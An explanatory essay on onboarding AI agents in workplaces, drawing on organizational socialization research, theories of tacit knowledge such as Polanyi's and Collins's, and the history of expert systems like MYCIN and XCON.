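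Their main example is a human resources employee who, after a merger, has to work out service dates for a group of staff, meaning the dates from which the company counts their employment. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and with a deadline approaching, it matters whom the employee contacts first. A more capable model would not necessarily do this better, because the hard part is getting the right information from these sources.

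Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly remove this kind of difficulty by supplying the materials and authority at the start. Barres and colleagues looked for six organizational conditions in 522 prominent benchmarks: dependence on other tasks, how information is distributed, who has authority, timing, conflicting incentives, and changes during the work. Only 118 (23%) claimed to include any. The share is rising and was 33% among benchmarks published in 2026. But even GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which use real professional work, included none of the six conditions, because the agent works alone with materials someone has already gathered.

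A language model coded the benchmarks from their papers, so the count would have missed anything that a paper did not describe. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which has a commercial interest in demand for new benchmarks because it supplies AI developers with experts to produce training data and tests. Tests with organizational content also exist outside the prominent group. Among 523 conference benchmarks that were explicitly organizational or based on games, 77% claimed at least one of the six conditions.

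Few benchmarks in either group involved unwritten knowledge. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks, 66 dealt with how information is distributed, usually by giving the agent documents that contradicted one another. Only four gave some of the knowledge to colleagues, and only two involved tacit knowledge. In the organizational and game-based group, 272 benchmarks dealt with how information is distributed, and in 19 of those the agent needed knowledge held by a colleague or another member of the organization.

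## How do organizations bring newcomers in, and what is the equivalent for agents?

Most organizations help newcomers acquire local knowledge by offering a course, a timetable, a mentor or at least a desk near somebody experienced. Van Maanen and Schein (1977) sorted these methods, which they called tactics, into pairs of opposites in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper published in 1979. Later research mostly uses six pairs.

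| Pair | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | An army puts a platoon of recruits through basic training together | A cabinetmaker takes on one apprentice |
| Formal or informal | Police recruits attend an academy before they join a station | A new waiter serves customers on the first evening |
| Sequential or random | A trainee accountant passes set exams in a set order | A new researcher helps on whichever project is short of people |
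| Fixed or variable | A graduate trainee changes department every six months | A junior lawyer becomes a partner whenever the partners decide |
| Serial or disjunctive | A nurse shadows the person who is leaving the post | A company hires its first data protection officer, who has no predecessor |
| Investiture or divestiture | A university hires a professor for a line of research and wants it continued | A military academy shaves recruits' heads and takes away their own clothes |

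Van Maanen and Schein wanted to know which tactics lead newcomers to do the job as they find it and which lead them to change it. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, explains the predictions in terms of anxiety. Newcomers who know exactly what others expect feel little anxiety and have little reason to try anything new, while very anxious ones conform or rebel. Moderate anxiety leaves room for new ideas. Epstein tested the predictions by interviewing 13 supervisors in the engineering group of an innovative computer firm, using a version of the theory with a seventh pair of tactics, about competition for promotion. Six of the seven predictions held. The other was that the firm's lack of fixed career timetables would make people anxious and conformist, which it evidently didn't.

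In 1986 Gareth Jones reduced the six pairs to a single scale. Institutionalized socialization, at one end, is collective, formal, sequential, fixed and serial, and affirms the newcomer's identity (investiture). Individualized socialization, at the other end, combines the six opposites. The single scale is convenient, but it changed the theory. For example, Van Maanen and Schein had expected fixed timetables to encourage innovation, but Jones put them at the end associated with conformity.

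*Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) raises a more serious problem with Jones's questionnaire. The original theory allowed for an employer who deliberately builds on each newcomer's strengths, but on the questionnaire "individualized" came to mean that the employer provides no training, no information about what comes next and no mentor. Studies that find institutionalized socialization works better may therefore partly be finding that some effort works better than none.

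### What goes with a good start

Two meta-analyses published in 2007 found that institutionalized tactics were associated with better adjustment among newcomers. Bauer and colleagues combined the results of 70 studies of newcomers, and Alan Saks and colleagues combined the results of 30 articles specifically on tactics. Bauer and colleagues have since updated their analysis with 183 samples.

Researchers measure adjustment in three main ways. Role clarity is knowing what the job requires. Task mastery is the newcomer's confidence that they can do it, which psychologists call self-efficacy. Social acceptance is having working relationships with colleagues and feeling like one of them. Institutionalized tactics correlated at 0.24 to 0.40 with these three measures and with a fourth, the newcomer's sense of fitting the job and organization. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means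 a perfect one, and Bauer and colleagues count anything above 0.26 as large.

Serial and investiture tactics, which involve experienced colleagues and affirm the newcomer's identity, had the strongest correlations in most cases, from 0.29 to 0.47. Sequential and fixed tactics, in which the organization tells newcomers what will happen and when, had correlations as high as 0.43, with role clarity. Collective and formal tactics had the weakest correlations, as low as 0.10 with task mastery, so training newcomers as a group and away from the job was only weakly related to how capable they felt.

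Bauer and colleagues also fitted a path model, which estimates each link in a chain while holding the other measured factors constant. Tactics were linked to all three kinds of adjustment, most strongly to role clarity. Newcomers with more task mastery or more social acceptance got better performance ratings from others (standardized coefficients of 0.26 and 0.21, respectively). Role clarity was linked to job satisfaction and well-being but had no significant link of its own to performance. Only social acceptance was linked to all five outcomes in the model, which also included commitment to the organization and intention to quit. The simple correlation between social acceptance and performance was 0.35, up from 0.21 in the 2007 analysis.

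These are associations, and in some of them cause and effect could be reversed. For example, colleagues may accept a newcomer more readily because the newcomer is already doing well. Only 40% of the studies included data from anyone besides the newcomers.

A structured start may also have drawbacks. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who had experienced structured, or "institutionalized", tactics reported less stress, less confusion about their role and less desire to leave, but they also made fewer attempts to change how the job was done. Graduates with a more individualized start rated their own performance higher, though this result deserves less weight because people are poor judges of their own performance.

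### Mentors and other insiders

Bauer and colleagues call mentoring and support from insiders arguably the most important influence on successful onboarding. Correlations between this support and adjustment ranged from 0.22 to 0.38. In the path model, mentoring was linked to performance through both social acceptance and task mastery, so a good mentor seems to help a newcomer join the group as well as learn the work. Mentoring was more closely related to role clarity in individualistic countries such as the United States and Australia (0.38) than in more collectivist ones such as China and Japan (0.17), perhaps because more newcomers in collectivist countries get this kind of help anyway.

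Colleagues can also harm a newcomer's adjustment. Undermining by insiders correlated with adjustment at between -0.39 and -0.50, stronger than the correlations for support, although these figures come from few studies.

*Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2020) found that newcomers adjusted better if a workstation was ready on their first day, and felt more accepted early on if they met their manager that day. Early adjustment had some relation to managers' ratings at nine months, but little to their ratings at twelve. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a workstation is working access to the files and tools it needs, which an administrator can set up and check before the first task.

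### One hour at an Indian call centre

Cable and colleagues ran a field experiment at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company whose call-centre staff often quit within months. Newcomers joined in batches of 15 to 25. They had two weeks of language training, about six weeks learning a client's procedures and about six more taking calls under supervision.

The researchers changed one hour of the first day for some batches. In one version, 96 newcomers heard a senior leader talk about opportunities to express themselves at Wipro. They worked alone on a survival puzzle, wrote about when they were at their best, and introduced that side of themselves to their future work group. They also got sweatshirts with their own names. In another version, 101 newcomers heard about Wipro's achievements, wrote about what made them proud to join, and got sweatshirts with the company's name. The remaining 408 had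 the usual introduction. All three groups received the same job training.

After about seven months, compared with the group that had focused on personal strengths, the share who had left was 47% higher in the usual group and 27% higher in the company-pride group. Wipro also supplied customer satisfaction scores for one client. The personal-strengths group scored higher than the usual group, but not significantly higher than the company-pride group.

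Those are large effects for one hour and two sweatshirts. But the researchers assigned people in whole batches, and the 96 people made up only about four to six batches, so one good trainer or an unusually friendly group could have substantially affected the results.

Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the Wipro study, of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, Cable and Staats state that Gino did not collect the Wipro data. Cable adds that they still hold these data and have reproduced the results. Gino led a laboratory experiment in the same paper, and neither co-author has ever had its raw data, so it is better to rely on the Wipro data alone.

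The extra hour contained almost nothing about how to do the job. If the effect is real, it can't have come from knowing more about the job, so no context file could reproduce it.

### Standard and local setup for agents

A company can give every AI agent the same instructions, which roughly corresponds to institutionalized socialization, or let each team or user configure their own agent.

Enterprise products commonly combine the two in layers. The model's developer sets some limits through training and its own rules. An administrator at the company using the product then adds instructions and permissions for everyone there. A team may also keep a context file for its own work, and users can save personal preferences.

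When layers conflict, the result depends on how the product enforces them. Software enforces permissions, so if the administrator has blocked outgoing email, a user's instruction to send a message fails whatever the model decides. But the product usually puts ordinary-language instructions into the context window together, and the model has to reconcile them. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but this ranking cannot settle every case.

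Suppose the company-wide file at Harrow Pumps has an instruction for agents to quote the date in the order system, but the sales desk's file has one to add four working days. If the company-wide file always takes precedence, Calder Foods gets the wrong date. Always following the more specific file would give Calder the right date, but it would also let any team write itself an exception to the company's rules on customer data.

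Epstein describes Schein's idea that the best result of socialization is a newcomer who accepts the organization's "pivotal" norms, the ones it cannot do without, and keeps some independence on the rest. A company can make the same division for agents, but it has to mark explicitly which rules no team may change and which are only defaults. Human newcomers work out much of this from how colleagues react when someone breaks a rule.

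The parallel between the two kinds of setup holds fairly well so far. A standard setup keeps agents consistent, and because one edit reaches every agent, corrections and mistakes spread equally fast. A local setup fits the team better, since the sales desk knows about the four days and the head office may not.

Local setups also take more work to maintain. If the sales desk, customer service and 30 account managers each keep a copy of the four-day rule, a change to five days means 32 edits, and probably nobody has a list of the copies. People remember outdated rules too, but a colleague will soon correct a salesperson who still quotes four days. An agent with an old file keeps following it until someone notices the error and traces it to the file. Harrow could keep the rule in one place and have the other files refer to it, but someone would still have to look for contradictions between different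 rules.

Cable and colleagues' criticism of the human research also applies here. Letting users configure their own agents could mean that the company helps each team describe how it works, or that it hands out accounts without further help. Both count as local setup, so a comparison between standard and local agents would mean little unless the researchers specified which kind they tested.

### Where the comparison fails

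Much of what onboarding does for people depends on how they feel. Starting a job is stressful, and one long-standing theory holds that structured programmes help by reducing uncertainty, which newcomers find unpleasant. This discomfort also leads them to ask questions. *Navigating Uncharted Waters* (Ellis, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed socialization as a source of stress and concluded that its harms, such as newcomers quitting or falling ill, were still largely unknown. Nobody has established that agents have any counterpart to this anxiety. A page of instructions may remove an ambiguity for an agent, but there is no reason to expect the agent to also benefit from feeling calmer, as a person would.

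Commitment and identity raise the same problem. Four of the five outcomes in Bauer and colleagues' path model concern how people feel about their work or whether they want to stay. Only the fifth, performance, clearly matters for an agent, because an agent does not resign. If the personal-strengths hour at Wipro worked, it was because people wanted others to recognize who they were.

The evidence on social acceptance may partly apply to agents, because acceptance affects how colleagues treat a newcomer, although the human studies did not test this. Colleagues explain things to people they accept and invite them to the meetings where decisions are made. An agent needs that access too, whether or not it has any feelings about belonging. The Team Agent users who kept conversations about hiring from the agent had good reasons, but a team that distrusts its agent will tell it less and may not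 bother to correct it.

Mentoring carries over to agents only in part. A company can assign someone to check an agent's work and correct it as a mentor would, but the correction lasts only if it is also stored.

### The proposal to onboard agents like employees

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (2026), Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller argues that companies get too little from AI because they have not reorganized work around it. He wants them to treat agents less like new technology and more like employees. Each agent would have a human supervisor and a job description that sets out its role and which decisions it may make. The company would regularly measure its performance against explicit standards. Fuller also recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with work that staff find frustrating, so that they see the agent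 as a solution to a problem they already have.

Others have made similar proposals. *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, from the human resources research firm i4cp, recommends that every agent have a manager who is responsible for its results. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* promises "incredible potential" to companies that onboard agents as rigorously as they onboard people. Workday sells software for managing both people and agents, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

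Much of this is sensible. An agent with a named supervisor and a written limit on its decisions is less likely to delete a database than one with neither, and managers already know how to write job descriptions. The approach also makes the people who run the work responsible for agents, and they usually know more about local practice than the IT department does.

But onboarding's success with people is poor evidence for it. Onboarding helps people largely by getting them socially accepted, while a job description mainly clarifies the role. A job description also describes work as it is imagined rather than as it is done, and even a careful one at Harrow could leave out the four working days.

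The comparison can also mislead colleagues about what the agent can do. A job title encourages them to expect the mix of abilities a person would have, which Team Agent lacked, and then to check the agent's work in the wrong places.

Accountability is different too. Employers can give people fairly broad access partly because employees answer for what they do and could lose their jobs. Fuller keeps humans responsible for oversight and risk, so when an agent makes a serious mistake, its supervisor answers for it. The supervisor's position is closer to a machine operator's than to an ordinary manager's.

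*To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) makes the same comparison, but several of its recommendations come from software engineering. It recommends giving each agent its own digital identity, narrowly limited permissions, reliable data from authoritative sources, and fixed controls to contain unpredictable model output. Few managers would impose such controls on a trusted colleague, but the controls address the permission failures behind several of the incidents at Amazon and elsewhere.

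Companies can also test agents in a way they could not test people. A company can give an agent the same task ten times with one set of instructions and ten times with another, then keep the better set. An agent's behaviour can change on the day its supplier replaces the underlying model, so a company should repeat its tests then rather than wait for the next scheduled review. i4cp advises reviewing agents every quarter because their behaviour may drift, but that interval suits people, whose habits change slowly.

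## Which unwritten knowledge can be put into words?

A job description or a context file can contain only what someone has put into words. Harrow Pumps could easily add the four-day rule, but it may not be able to add Priya's sense of how much apology the buyer at Calder Foods wants. If writing down the second kind of knowledge only takes more effort, a company could eventually write down everything its agents need. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for about eighty years over whether some knowledge can't be put into words, however hard people try.

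### Why a rule is never enough by itself

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't know how to apply them.

Ryle argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a theory and then putting it into practice. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly, since they may pick one that does not fit. If doing it well required considering another rule first, that would require yet another, and nobody would ever act. So know-how has to come before the use of rules.

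Jason Stanley, at first with Timothy Williamson, has rejected this distinction, arguing that knowing how is just one kind of knowing that (recounted in Kremer 2017, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*). The dispute matters less to a company than to a philosopher, because even if Priya's skill consists of knowing some truth about this buyer, she may not be able to put it into words that would help a colleague.

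A related argument, which draws on Wittgenstein, is that applying any rule requires understanding beyond the rule itself. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the sociologist Harry Collins illustrates this with school algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation, with rules such as "change side change sign". But the pupil must already know, for example, that x means the same in chalk as in print and that it can stand for different numbers in different problems. Even a full list of such rules, which would amount to a list of every past use of x, wouldn't settle how to use x the next time.

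The sales desk's rule has the same problem. Someone who reads "add four working days for inspection" may wonder whether it applies to spare parts, or to a pump that has already passed inspection. Harrow can add a rule for each case, but those rules will have unclear cases too.

The regress shows that no set of instructions is complete, but not that any particular fact is impossible to write down. In practice, people stop explaining once the reader knows how to proceed, and an agent's general training already covers much of what it needs. It will know what a working day is, for example, but not that Harrow's inspectors take the last week of July off.

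### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his examples. People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. A witness can show others what a face looked like by using a police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. But the witness must match each drawing against memory, and can't explain how they do that either.

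Polanyi's explanation was about attention. Someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail and relies on the feel of the handle in their palm without focusing on it. A pianist who starts to focus on their fingers falters. On this account, skilled people depend on many small clues that help them only when they aren't focusing on those clues.

The pianist example shows that performers cannot watch their own fingers and play well at the same time. It does not show whether someone else could watch and describe what the fingers do.

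### The laser that nobody built from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The following year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Several of the people he spoke to had tried using written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls, or someone with experience moving between laboratories.

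Some scientists deliberately withheld details. One at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough for others to repeat it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed the details they didn't know to ask about.

Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a laser with a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Someone working from a circuit diagram would stand the capacitor on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would probably copy its layout, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. They could succeed without understanding why the position mattered.

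Information that laboratories did pass on could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these laboratories' lasers worked.

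The study is weaker evidence about the limits of writing than it appears, since the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Physicists later explained the capacitor problem in terms of inductance. But a second case suggests that such gaps can last a long time. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

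### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In a 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is unstated.

People can put any given piece of relational knowledge into words, but it may go unstated because they are keeping it secret, or because they don't realize that someone else lacks it or that it matters. The position of the capacitor was relational knowledge. Collins and Thorne point out that more of it keeps appearing as people try new things, so nobody ever finishes writing it down.

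Somatic knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is riding a bicycle. Physicists can describe how a bicycle stays up, but a rider can't work through the equations fast enough to use them. Collins does not regard somatic knowledge as beyond machines, because a machine might be fast enough.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals keep their knowledge current by living in that community. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion, and someone who repeats it mechanically may seem hostile or mad.

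Collins found a more specialized example among physicists who study gravitational waves. He sent several of them a physics professor's paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. They all chose to ignore it, although one said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. Their reasons included the paper's style, the unfamiliar journal and a sense that this line of criticism was out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within small, closed groups. Collins thinks machines will not acquire collective knowledge in the foreseeable future.

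### Can tacit knowledge be converted?

Much of the management literature is more optimistic. In 1995, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi proposed that organizations create knowledge through four conversions, which *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) summarizes.

| Conversion | From and to | Example at Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Socialization (a narrower sense than in research on newcomers) | Tacit to tacit | A trainee sits beside Priya and listens to her calls |
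| Externalization | Tacit to explicit | Priya writes down her advice on difficult calls |
| Combination | Explicit to explicit | A manager merges her notes with the customer service policy |
| Internalization | Explicit to tacit | The trainee follows the notes until they become habit |

Drawing on Polanyi, Tsoukas argues in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do, although they can find new ways of talking about their work. He objects to treating it as explicit knowledge that no one has yet put into words. On this view, Priya's notes might well help a trainee, but they would not be her skill in written form.

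The evidence for the four conversions is also thin. Steven Gourlay concludes that three of the four are plausible but that simpler explanations fit all the evidence for them (abstract reproduced in Klein, 2006, *Gourlay on Tacit Knowledge*). Nonaka and Georg von Krogh replied to their critics in 2009. According to Chuma and colleagues, the two placed tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and accepted that nobody can represent the embodied knowledge at the tacit end.

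Collins's categories settle part of this dispute. Tsoukas's objection is convincing for Priya's telephone manner, but it is a weak argument against writing down the four-day rule, which is relational knowledge and takes hardly any skill to use.

### Polanyi's paradox and machines that learn from examples

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has written, so if people cannot state how they do a task, nobody can program a computer to do it. The economist David Autor named this problem "Polanyi's paradox". It seemed to protect many kinds of work from automation, and extracting rules from experts did prove difficult.

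Machine learning avoids this problem because a model learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. This works even for Polanyi's own example, recognizing a face. Chuma and colleagues describe a webcam system that recognizes up to 30 people at once, using measurements of each face that no one can interpret. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system. Similarly, a language model learns to write a tactful letter without anyone giving it a theory of tact.

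A model's description of expert work can sometimes also include what experts leave out. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and summarized their method in three steps. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) instead gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a set of 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking. People who had never tutored maths then wrote replies to other children's mistakes, in groups of about 90.

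| Guidance the novices received | Points by which they scored below experts, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from the interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, drawn from the conversations | -0.09 (slightly above the experts) |

GPT-4o also scored the replies, so the novices may have improved partly by writing in a style that the model rates highly. Replies written with the conversation-based steps were rated more caring than those written with the interview-based steps, but their usefulness did not differ significantly. The conversation-based steps included acknowledging the child's effort and finishing with encouragement. Any tutor could have put that advice into words, and the interview-based version did list encouragement, but only as one option among many. Cho and colleagues take their results as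 support for Polanyi, but what the experts left out looks more like relational knowledge that they hadn't thought to emphasize.

Learning from examples works only where there are examples. Tutoring, tact and most office conventions are well represented in public text, but Harrow's private habits and anything that changed after the model's training ended are not. An agent may fill part of this gap by learning from examples of local work, but Priya's telephone calls provide none unless someone records them.

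### Collins on language models

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come much closer to human socialization than rule-based programs did, because they absorb language as people use it. But he argues that they miss early childhood, when people learn from a few trusted people what is true and how to behave. Language models start instead with the internet, where mainstream and fringe views can look alike. He also noted that ChatGPT forgot each conversation when it ended, though agent memory has since partly removed this limitation.

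Collins and Thorne go further, arguing that models seem to get cleverer largely because people keep writing down more answers, and that models fail on new kinds of question. They tested this with a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the original puzzle, a game-show contestant is more likely to win a car by switching boxes after the host reveals a goat. All 20 models they tried in April 2025 advised switching to win the car, whereas all ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

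Those models are now old, but a newer model's success would not settle the question. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle because people would have discussed it online, and the same reason could explain a model's success on any published puzzle.

New mathematics is a better test because there is no written answer for a model to absorb. Chuma and colleagues report that the AI system AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They also describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, that came from work with the Fable model in July 2026. Collins and Thorne allow that machines can contribute to fields with very settled rules, and mathematics may be one. But these results are hard to reconcile with the general claim that models fail when humans haven't already written the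 answer.

In the philosophical work *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that a model can have tacit knowledge, meaning internal structures that guide its output without being stated as rules. In one experiment she discusses, researchers edited a model's internal association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate, so the edit had changed more than one memorized sentence. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Her notion of tacit knowledge is also thinner than Polanyi's.

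Neither answer addresses Collins and Thorne's point about access. A model has no access to what colleagues agreed in an unrecorded conversation, however well it reasons. Collins and Thorne say models are cut off from expert talk partly because nobody invites them to the discussions. They concede that a model placed among physicists might pick up some of their understanding, as Collins did over 45 years, although he still lacked a physicist's general training. In a company, managers decide which meetings an agent can attend, so this barrier is partly a matter of policy.

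### The three kinds in the six domains

Somatic knowledge matters little to an agent doing office work, though it would matter to a Harrow fitter who can feel when a seal is tight. All six domains of what newcomers learn contain both relational and collective knowledge. The division in the table is a judgement, and some entries could be classified differently.

| Domain | Relational: someone could write it down | Collective: it shifts with the group |
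|---|---|---|
| Performance proficiency | How many days to add for inspection | When a rough answer now is better than a careful one tomorrow |
| People | Who has promised a customer a call | How familiar to be with a colleague after a quarrel |
| Politics | Who expects to approve a new date | When to press an objection and when to drop it |
| Language | What "delivery" means at Harrow | Whether "fine" in a message means agreement or annoyance |
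| Goals and values | Which of two goals managers usually put first | When an exception would seem reasonable to everyone |
| History | Why the team dropped a supplier | Which old failures still count against a proposal |

Sundaresan, who proposes a system for sharing agents' memories, says such memory can begin to capture only relational knowledge. He doesn't test this claim, and it may be too pessimistic, since people leave traces of collective judgements in their messages. But even relational knowledge can be hard to get when people have reasons to withhold it, as the laser scientists did and as tactful colleagues do with office politics.

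Probably only part of Priya's judgement about apologies can be put into words. If Harrow recorded her calls, a model might extract some rules from them, perhaps as simple as giving the new date before the reason for the delay. But those rules would describe only one buyer. If that buyer left Calder Foods, Priya would probably notice within a call or two that the successor wanted something different, while the rules in the file would stay the same.

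## What did expert systems show about extracting know-how from experts?

From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers tried to turn judgement like Priya's into rules by building expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist at one narrow task, such as choosing antibiotics or checking orders for computers. A programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote the answers down as if-then rules, which a program chained together to reach a conclusion.

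### How the rules produced advice

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It had 200 rules in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of them in full. If an organism from a patient's sample is gram-negative (a result from a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is bacteroides. Another rule, in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, lists five drugs to choose from if the organism is bacteroides, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top.

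MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it looked up every rule that could establish it, including the first one above, which required three facts. When no other rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it, and skipped the rule if the doctor didn't know.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but enters 0.8 for growth without oxygen. MYCIN would take the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiply it by the rule's 0.6, giving 0.48 for bacteroides. Certainty factors were only loosely based on probability theory.

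Because each rule stood alone, a programmer could add or change one without rewriting the program. A doctor could also answer a question from MYCIN with "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. But William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues that such rules leave out the medical reasons behind them and the strategy for using them. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to use tetracycline anyway if a child's life is in danger. The Xerox technicians had a similar complaint about repair instructions that didn't explain the machine.

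### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum (1977) argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that a program's performance depends mainly on how much specialist knowledge it has, and only secondarily on how it reasons. That made interviewing experts the slowest and most important part of the work, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum thought much of this knowledge stayed private because experts were unable, rather than unwilling, to describe it, and wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

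Experts skip steps when they describe their job, partly because practice has blended together steps that a beginner takes one at a time. They also tend to give textbook reasons for decisions they made by recognizing a pattern. A lung specialist might identify a disease from the shape of a curve and afterwards list the official criteria. A program built on those criteria would miss some of the cases the specialist catches. Specialists disagree with one another too, so a knowledge engineer who interviews two of them may have to choose between their rules.

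The work was sometimes quick. PUFF, a system for diagnosing lung disease, had 55 rules, none of them in a textbook. Feigenbaum's group got them from a single specialist in less than 50 hours of interviews and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close the match had to be. The task was unusually narrow, and most of the data came from an instrument. The engineers had also built the rules around 100 real cases instead of asking the specialist for general principles. The gaps and contradictions that came up sometimes surprised or frustrated him.

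### How much experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for getting a fuller account from experts. Typically, an interviewer takes each expert through a task step by step, asking at each point what they noticed, what they decided and what else they might have done, and then combines several experts' answers. To measure omissions, researchers compare this account with what the experts say unaided. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes one such study, in which researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open the windpipe and then interviewed them about it.

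Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that when experts describe a complex task, they leave out about 70% of the decisions they make in it. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) also cite research from several fields in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* in which experts often left out critical judgements and decisions.

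The 70% figure is rough. Yates and colleagues give it in the description of a course that teaches the method. It counts trivial and vital decisions alike, and the interviews used as the standard may themselves miss something. It is also somewhat uncertain how much the fuller accounts help learners. Training based on cognitive task analysis consistently works better than experts' unaided teaching, but Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that the lessons in earlier comparisons also differed in design, so the better content may not explain all of the difference.

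How much an omission matters also depends on the reader. A language model can fill in many of the steps a surgeon forgets to mention, but it can't supply a local rule such as Harrow's four working days.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The computer maker Digital Equipment let customers choose the parts in their computers. Its VAX-11/780 alone had about 400 possible components, and some orders combined parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. Employees called technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a program to check the orders, first called R1 and later XCON. It also added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components in an order fitted together.

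McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program acquired its rules. He started with two manuals and an engineer's breakdown of the task. After three person-months he had about 250 rules, which could handle simple orders, and he guessed that this was half of what the program needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

Most of the new rules came from the program's mistakes. McDermott showed experts the program's output, and when they found an error, the conversation produced a rule to correct it and usually several more about related situations that the error had brought to mind. He concluded that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when they saw what the program got wrong. The experts swore they had told him everything about two parts of the task, but they had left things out.

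In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. But the 50 orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for, and between May and December 1980 factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of those reports were mistaken, and another fifth came from errors in the data people entered, but many of the rest involved wrong or missing rules.

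One complaint was about a feature that worked as McDermott had intended. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. A factory manager explained that this made the diagrams useless for assembly, because the factory assembled what it could of an incomplete order while asking the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. The designers had automated the work as they imagined it, and the correction took less than a person-month once somebody had mentioned the factory's practice.

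| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| Mid-1980, after a rewrite that removed duplication | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

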